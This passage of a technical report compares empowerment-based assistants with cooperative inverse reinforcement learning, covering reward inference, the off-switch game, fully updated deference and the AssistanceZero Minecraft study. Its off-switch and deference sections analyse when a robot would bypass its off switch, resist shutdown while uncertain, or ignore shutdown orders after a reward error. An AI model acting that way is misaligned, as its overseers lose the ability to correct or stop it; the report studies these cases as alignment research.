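# Assistance without value inference: empowerment and contrastive methods compared with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

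## What must an assistant know about the person it helps?

In this literature, an AI assistant is a machine that acts in the same environment as a person in order to benefit them. Examples include robots that fetch and carry, and software that completes a line of code or finds a folder. The person knows what they want but rarely tells the machine in full. Most research has the machine infer the person's aims from what they do. A smaller line of work has the machine increase what the person is able to do, without inferring their aims.

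Suppose a robot shares a corridor with a person carrying a heavy box. At the far end are two rooms with closed doors, and the person may be heading for either. The robot could watch how the person walks, work out which room they want and open that door before they arrive. It could also make both rooms easier to reach without working out the destination, by moving a trolley out of the way and wedging both doors open. A correct guess may save the person more time, but a wrong one leaves them holding the box in front of a closed door.

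Fern and Tadepalli (2010) write in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that an assistant unsure of the person's goal can help with the most likely goals, take actions that help with many possible goals, or ask. They thought asking was often difficult because people and computers lacked a common language. This is less of a problem now that software can converse fluently, but a person carrying a box may still not want to answer questions at every door.

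Ten years later Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, described a nearly identical scene with four doors. The person wants door C. A robot that infers goals wrongly concludes that the person wants B and opens it. A robot that only tries to widen the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A and D shut because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. In their simulated grid world, inferring the goal worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true one. Widening the person's options succeeded more often when the list was long or omitted the true goal, though the simulated person took more steps to reach it.

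An assistant may help with many goals at once and still rely on beliefs about which goal the person has. At each step, Fern and Tadepalli's assistant considers the goals that the person's behaviour has not yet ruled out and picks the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by how probable each goal was at the start. The approach that this report contrasts with inference uses no belief about which goal is real. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls it "goal-agnostic assistance".

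### One world, two actors

Both approaches describe the corridor as a Markov decision process with two actors. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the person and the robot stand and which doors are open. At each step the person and the robot each choose an *action* from their own set, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each new state depends only on the present state and the two actions, not on anything earlier.

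The number of states depends on what the designer chooses to record. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a small game in which a computer player opens doors for a person crossing a grid. The grid has 49 squares, and either one of the four doors around the person is open or none is, so the game has 49 × 5 = 245 states.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person and the robot each have one, and Fern and colleagues state that the person's need not be optimal in any sense. A *reward* is a number given to each step for how good it is for the person, for instance 1 on entering the room they want and 0 otherwise. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.59 if it arrives after five steps and 0.35 after ten. The *value* of a state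 or an action is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. A robot that opens the right door early raises that sum by shortening the person's journey.

The reward represents what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the reward as a function with a parameter θ that the person knows but the robot does not. In the corridor, θ would be "left" or "right". The person and the robot receive the same reward, and this setup is the best-known form of assistance game.

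Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use this notation almost unchanged, with the same states, two action sets and transition probabilities. Their definition of the process still includes a reward function, but their assistant neither receives nor estimates it.

### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the classic statement of the problem, identifies the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy. A person who walks to the left room may want something in that room, may want to pass the window on the way, or may want nothing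 in particular, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every walk optimal. The paper proposes choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible heuristic, but it adds an assumption that does not come from the behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two further problems with building an assistant this way. First, a robot that learns from a person's morning routine that coffee is rewarding should aim to get coffee for the person, not for itself. This is easily solved by making the person's reward the robot's objective. The second problem is harder to solve. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it observes is performing the task efficiently, but a person who knows that a robot is watching may do better to slow down and demonstrate the task.

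People also make mistakes, so assuming that every action is optimal leads to wrong inferences about them. The usual fix is to model the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably they choose the better action. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 (e/(e + 1)), and 99.3% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the chance of error approaches zero. A negative β describes someone who favours the worse option.

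Suppose that in the corridor a step towards the wanted room is worth 1, a step towards the other room is worth 0, and the robot begins with even odds. Under this model, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives the left room a probability of 73% after one step to the left and 88% after two. A robot that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.3% after a single step, so if the person was only stepping round a trolley on the way to the other room, the robot is almost certain of something false. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, through experiments and analysis, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps to avoid the harm. The formula also leaves the unit of reward open, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same choices.

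*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for this formula. The only assumption is that the person's choices earn a satisfactory reward on average. Many patterns of choice meet that condition, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions. The closer the person comes to the best possible reward, the larger β is.

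The derivation shows that the model is economical, but not that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that marketing research widely uses a rival model, in which people maximise a randomly disturbed utility, and argues that inferring people's values accurately requires a richer account of their limits. Boltzmann rationality is still the standard model, and recent work tends to amend it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) considers language models trained on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and sets β for each comparison according to how reliable the judgement is likely to be.

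Fern and colleagues use the formula more cautiously than most. Their assistant starts with a Boltzmann model of the person, gives it the weight of a modest number of earlier observations, and lets the person's actions gradually outweigh it. In the door game, played by 12 graduate students, the assistant cut the number of actions players needed by 51% with one method of choosing doors and by 55% with another. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. These are good results, but the conditions favoured inference because the set of possible goals was fixed and known, and the software assigned each player a goal from it.

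### Influence measured in bits

An assistant that doesn't estimate the reward needs another quantity to increase. The usual choice is the person's influence, meaning how much what happens next depends on their actions. Mutual information measures this influence.

Start with uncertainty. A lamp that is on half the time and off half the time, with no way to predict which, has an *entropy* of 1 bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. In symbols, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. Take a switch that is equally often up and down. If it works, its position settles whether the lamp is on, no uncertainty remains, and the switch carries 1 bit about the lamp. If someone has cut the wire, the position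 of the switch is no guide to the lamp and the mutual information is 0. A loose connection that obeys the switch nine times in ten gives about 0.53 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.)

If an electrician wires the switch upside down, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, because up now reliably means off. The measure shows that the switch affects the lamp, but not whether the effect is the one the person wanted. It also depends on how often the switch is in each position. If the switch is up 99% of the time, a perfect connection carries only 0.08 bits, because the lamp was already nearly predictable. Researchers therefore distinguish the influence people exert as they actually behave from the most they could exert, which they call empowerment.

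In the corridor, the person's action corresponds to the switch, and the place where they end up corresponds to the lamp. Suppose the person goes left, goes right or stops, each with probability one third, and the only outcomes recorded are the left room, the right room and the corridor. With both doors shut, every action ends in the corridor, so the mutual information is 0. With one door open it is 0.92 bits, and with both open it is 1.58 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the same general rule: empowerment is zero when the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, and greatest when every action has a distinct outcome. The robot can compute all three figures without assuming anything about which room the person prefers.

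We can also measure in bits how uncertain an inferring assistant is about the person's goal. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the expected number of their assistant's offers that the person turns down is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. If the person is equally likely to want either of two rooms, the entropy is 1 bit, so the assistant offers at most one wrong door on average. The result assumes that the person is competent alone and always accepts useful help, and that the assistant's wrong offers carry no penalty. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that blocks the right-hand door while opening the left one.

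### What "unsupervised" leaves out, and what it keeps

In this report, an *unsupervised* assistant is one that learns to help without reward labels that score its actions, preference ratings that compare pairs of outcomes, or a model of what the person values (an estimate of θ).

The case for helping people without inferring their goals is that information about those goals is often unreliable. Myers and colleagues observe that people may act against their stated goals, not know their goals, or change their preferences. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that behaviour may not be enough to identify a person's goals, so it works from people's possible goals instead of their actual ones.

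Assistants that do not infer a person's values still need information about people. The method of Myers and colleagues relies on observing the person's actions, which they name as a main limitation because those actions may be hard to observe in a deployed system. They also tested it only with simulated people. The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does not infer a goal, but it learns from human-written text and completes the stretches that a language model can predict.

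Some of these methods also model the person, though the model is more limited than a model of their values. Du and colleagues' grid-world robot assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring square, which is a claim about ability. Methods that plan for many possible goals need more. The measure analysed in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) requires a list of candidate goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. Myers and colleagues train their assistant without assuming Boltzmann rationality, but they do assume it in their proof that influence and reward are connected.

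Du and colleagues still use an ordinary reward for general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and add the person's influence to it. A designer has to write that reward and decide how much weight the influence term gets.

The description of the world's states is the least visible input. In the corridor with both doors shut, the person's influence came to 0 bits. If the designer had also recorded where in the corridor the person stopped, going left, going right and stopping in the middle would count as three different outcomes. The person would then have 1.58 bits of influence, the same as with both doors open, so the assistant would gain nothing by opening a door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a room, where people care whether it is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. They prove that an assistant that maximises influence can prefer to give a person control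 over details irrelevant to every goal they might have, while blocking all of those goals.

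## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning work, and what does it guarantee?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game as a tuple, which is a list of the parts that a designer must supply:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

As before, S is the set of states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the human's and the robot's sets of actions. T gives the transition probabilities and γ is the discount factor. Θ is the set of reward parameters the human might have, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for taking actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s when the parameter is θ. P₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.

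The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀, and θ stays the same throughout. The person sees θ. The robot does not, but it knows P₀, so it starts with the correct probability for each possible θ. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it cannot work out θ from the rewards it receives.

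In the corridor, the robot and the person share a reward, so if the robot opens the wrong door, both lose the same amount. The robot therefore benefits from learning about θ, because it can make better choices later. The person benefits from this too, so they may take a slightly worse step now to make the destination obvious. The designer does not have to add a separate reward for teaching or learning, because the shared reward already gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

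In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the person is part of the environment and behaves in a fixed way, so they may reveal their goal by accident but have no incentive to do so.

### Finding the best pair of policies

A solution to the game is an *optimal policy pair*, meaning one policy for the person and one for the robot that together earn the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over P₀. Problems in which two players share a reward but see different things are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the person and the robot see all the same things except θ.

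Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker. They introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not see θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "if you want the left room, step left; if you want the right room, step right". The person, who alone knows θ, applies the rule. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard type of problem in which one actor cannot see the whole state and acts on a probability distribution over what it might be.

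The paper's first theorem is that this POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter, and that for every pair of policies in the game the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. A world with 245 states and ten possible rewards gives 2,450 hidden states. It follows that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In the corridor, the robot would only need to store one number, the probability that the person wants the left room.

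If the person has five actions and there are ten possible rewards, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly ten million, to choose from at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. But *AssistanceZero* (2025), which handles much larger games, describes the earlier work as limited to around ten or fewer reward parameters.

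### Why an expert makes a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues criticise inverse reinforcement learning because efficient behaviour may not be the best way to teach a robot, and they support this criticism with a small example.

A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Because the robot acts only once, its best choice is the one that would be optimal if θ equaled the mean of its updated belief.

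Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. A robot that knows this rule and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

An expert who ignores the robot follows a different rule. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ and one of each is always worth 1, so the expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. At θ = 0.49 the expert makes two staples. The robot then believes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. But the person is almost indifferent between the two products, and would have been better off with 50 of each:

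| Person makes (θ = 0.49) | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own turn, the person gains 4.10 on the robot's. Over both turns, making one of each yields a total of 51, making two staples yields 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips yields 92θ. In equilibrium, the person therefore makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), where 51 is at least as large as both other totals.

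Averaged over all values of θ, the gain in this example is small. The expert and the robot together earn 69, while the teaching person and the robot earn about 69.3. But the example proves that a person who knows how the robot learns has a reason to depart from the behaviour the robot expects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

The experiment tested the idea on a larger problem. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward on each square depended on either 3 or 10 features, each spread around a known point on the map. θ gave the weight of each feature, and the experiment used 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The "expert" person drove straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned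 where that square was and little else. The "instructive" person chose a route that balanced its own reward against how closely the route's features matched those the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. If two areas had high rewards, this person visited both.

The robot did better after instructive demonstrations on all three measures: how much reward it lost by not knowing θ, how accurately it estimated the rewards, and how closely the behaviour implied by its estimates matched the behaviour implied by the true rewards. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because three weights are easier to teach. The robot learned best when it assumed that the person was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed that the person behaved randomly, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards fitted the same route equally well.

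### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether a robot in a CIRL game has the same reason.

In this model, the robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or press the off switch, which yields 0.

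In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once, which is the average loss that Alice's refusals prevent (0.4 × 20).

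The first theorem of the off-switch paper generalises this. If the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0, then waiting is never worse than the best alternative. If the robot also thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The advantage of waiting, written Δ, is the smaller of two amounts:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

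The first amount, 18 in the hotel example, is what the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second, 8, is the harm it would risk by acting immediately.

The result depends on the switch press giving the robot information about whether its action is good. A rational person presses the switch only when the action is bad, so a robot that has the same goals as the person should allow the press. If a random event such as lightning triggered the switch, it would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, and the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it.

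The robot's incentive to ask weakens as it becomes more certain. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5. If the whole range lies above zero, Rob gains nothing by asking.

When people make mistakes, the advantage of waiting can become negative. Suppose an action is worth either +2 or −2 and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so they decide correctly 88% of the time. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good expects 0.40 from acting and 0.96 from waiting, so it waits. A robot that is 95% sure expects 1.80 from acting and 1.66 from waiting, so it bypasses the switch. The robot stops waiting once it is more than 88% sure, which is the rate at which the person decides correctly.

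Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how fast the person's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, so it measures how well the person's decisions follow their interests. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks to zero, the first term disappears, and a robot facing a fallible person is left with the second, which is a loss. This is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

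Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In the off-switch paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Two later papers show that the incentive to defer can also fail when the person is rational. Neth returns to the hotel worth between −10 and 90 and supposes that Rob sometimes mistakes a yes for a no, or that Alice sometimes misreports what she wants. If such errors happen more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then ignore it, but deferring means giving up the option to overrule her.

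Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that knows something the person does not. A person wants to delete some files, and only they know whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

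| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the pair earns 7/4. So under the best pair of policies, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. When the person knows less than that, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less.

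### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide, whereas real assistants can learn in many ways and over time. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that estimates θ from a series of orders given by a person who sometimes errs. As the estimate improved, the robot obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It did better than a robot that always obeyed if its model included every feature the person cared about. When features were missing, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot.

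This leads to the main objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong, which leaves the second and third equally likely.

Suppose the AI can get 50 points out of 100 by pursuing a compromise between the two functions, and people acting on their own would get 60 on whichever is correct. Switching off is then better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one. If it's much more capable than people, this might earn 95. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist the switch while it is still uncertain. The off-switch paper had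 acknowledged this gap: a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Making people's behaviour uninformative does not help, because the AI had a reason to defer only while it believed that people's actions reflected the correct function. If they do, it can learn that function by watching them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the AI ends up confidently pursuing something terrible only if its prior gave zero probability to what people really want, and that a designer should not choose such a prior. He added that if the prior left out the true function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would probably still be far better off than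 without help. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action, so under the off-switch argument the AI would ask permission for that too unless it were sure that observing was harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He added that any rule for learning values that people now know how to write would settle on something far from what they want. An AI with a perfect rule would do the right thing, but it still would not let people correct it.

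The two positions disagree mainly about whether anyone can write a good enough prior, and less about the off switch itself. If the prior includes the true θ and the AI has learned it, people have little need of the switch. But if everything the prior allows is far from the truth, the AI may learn all it can, settle on something false, and lose its reason to defer when people most need to stop it. I therefore think the objection refutes the claim that uncertainty about θ protects against a badly chosen prior, but not the claim that uncertainty makes a reasonably well-designed assistant more cautious while it is learning.

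Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the first claim fails. A programmer's sign error gives the robot the wrong reward function in 10% of cases. The robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With the sign error, the robot calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, so it takes that option whatever the person orders, and also ignores an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1, the person loses 50, which makes the game worse on average than not playing. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, and it cannot bypass the switch, the person can earn 0.9 on average. The robot's uncertainty about θ does not help, because the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain. *Corrigibility Transformation*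 (2025) makes the related point that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to optimise a person's utility, which is itself an unsolved problem.

### What the theorems guarantee

The CIRL theorems guarantee that an optimal policy pair earns the highest possible expected reward for the person, given the prior P₀, the set of rewards Θ, and two players who each follow their part of the pair. Each of these conditions limits how far the result applies to a real person.

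The prior matters because "highest expected reward" is an average over P₀. If the designer's prior is wrong, the policy that is best under it may work poorly for the people the robot meets.

The set Θ is a stricter limit, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. If the person in the corridor is heading for a fire exit but Θ contains only "left" and "right", their steps only shift the robot's belief between two wrong answers. The definition also requires θ to stay fixed, so it excludes people whose preferences change during the game.

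Coordinated play is the least realistic condition. Suppose the person can knock on the wall before setting off. One knock for left and two for right is an optimal convention, and so is the reverse. If the person follows one and the robot follows the other, the robot opens the wrong door every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction assumes the ability to program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave the coordination problem to later work.

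Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A literal robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. They proved that a literal robot with a teaching person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who is not teaching. They then used demonstrations from 60 people, who moved around a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some of the people knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. Even with these people, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suggest that this is because people vary in how much they teach. The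 best response to an ideal teacher is therefore risky to use with real people.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) weakens the coordination condition by letting the person and the assistant learn their policies separately over many rounds. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. The total shortfall from that level over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree at the start on a shared code linking the person's actions to the assistant's policies, the total grows only as about √T. The players no longer need to begin with matching policies, but the guarantee still holds only if the person follows the learning algorithm written for them.

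*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL assistant shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. The proof assumes that the assistant can determine the model's hidden variable from its observations, controls whether it shuts down, and knows what the person has observed, and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

None of these results guarantees that the robot's belief converges to a real person's values. Even in the staples game, where every assumption holds, a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 41/92. That is enough to choose the best action, so optimal play doesn't require it to learn more. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain convergence in their repeated game, but only for a robot whose prior includes the true θ and whose model of the person's errors is right. The CIRL paper ends by recommending machines that "provably converge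 to the right purpose as they go along", but this is a goal for future research, not one of its theorems.

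## Can cooperative inverse reinforcement learning be solved at a useful size?

The POMDP that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived from the assistance game is hard to solve because the robot's belief about θ changes with each action the person takes. A plan is therefore a tree, with a first action for the robot and a separate follow-up for each action the person might take. If the robot and the person each have three actions, there are 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and 1,594,323 three-step plans. Exact methods discard plans that aren't best for any belief, but they still have to build and compare a great many.

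The coordinator's rules for the person are a second source of difficulty, which Malik and colleagues measured in a cooking game. The two players prepare a meal one ingredient at a time, and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player can add one, add the other or wait. A rule picks one of these three actions for each recipe, so three recipes give 3³ = 27 rules for the person. Combined with the robot's three actions, that makes 81 options at every step. The standard method took 4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four.

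The improved method first fixes how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. Because the person knows θ, the planner can calculate the person's best action directly instead of listing every rule. This leaves three options per step instead of 81, and the method solved games with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. The tree of plans remains, though, and adding a third ingredient raised the time to five seconds.

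Other researchers replaced planning with learning, but their games were also small. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together on a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects. One network stood in for the person and knew which of two kinds of object to collect, so θ had only two possible values. The other network was the assistant, which was not told the goal. When each move by the first network reduced the score, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the first network alone and 4.0 when the assistant also knew the goal. Real people who later took the first network's place also scored higher with the assistant than without it.

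### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

In 2025, *AssistanceZero* introduced a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. θ is the finished house, which only the person can see, as a transparent blueprint. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

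There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the houses used in the game come from a collection of houses that people built earlier, so they have regularities that an assistant can learn. The assistant can also help in some ways while knowing little about the goal. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like.

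The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of *model-free* reinforcement learning. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards it earns, without learning to predict what will happen next. The assistant trained with a fixed simulated person and ended up contributing nothing. The researchers' explanation is that an untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it mainly learns to stop placing them. The shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes it hard for the assistant to tell which of its own actions helped.

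Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type, raised its share of the house to 7%. The researchers warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to earn more reward by doing the work itself.

### Prediction and search

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can simulate a chess move because the rules determine the new position and who has won. An assistant doesn't know the next state or the reward in advance, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ.

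AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with a memory of everything both players have done so far, and the network has four outputs. Two of them are also in AlphaZero: a policy, which suggests promising actions, and an estimate of the value of the current situation. The third predicts the goal and the fourth predicts the person's next action. Each round of search uses them as follows:

1. Starting from the present, choose the assistant's action with the highest score, Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history, Q is the average value that earlier simulations found for the action, π is the policy output, N counts earlier visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.
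2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction, and work out the new state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation the search has not visited before, take the network's estimate of its value, and use it to update Q for every action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search visited most often.

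A list of 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities would not fit in any computer, so the network instead gives the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers. Suppose a location is either stone or empty in the blueprint. If the network gives stone a probability of 70%, placing a stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40% it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait and see what the person does. This works because the reward for a block depends only on what the blueprint shows at that location. A goal such as "every room must connect to the hall" depends on many locations at once, so its reward could not be calculated separately for each one.

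The true blueprint is available during training, so the program can correct the goal prediction directly. It also adjusts the action prediction towards what the simulated person did, the value towards the rewards that followed, and the policy towards the actions the search selected. Without its memory, the assistant contributed nothing.

The researchers then tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set:

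| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search during testing did not change the result. The search had already improved the network during training, so the advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation while the assistant is helping.

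### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant trained with an unrealistic human model may fail to help real people. The researchers compared eight human models with recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Two of the models learned to build by maximising reward, one of them with a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. They predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast, completing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Three others learned by *behaviour cloning*, or imitating the recorded actions. They predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated, and the best of them had built only 17% after five minutes.

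The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with search by looking for rewarding actions while staying close to what people do. The best of these completed 44% in five minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 95% for people, and it predicted nearly as accurately as pure imitation. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the reward-maximising models the worst. This is direct evidence that a convenient model of human rationality can produce a poor assistant.

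### Comparison with imitation, and a study with people

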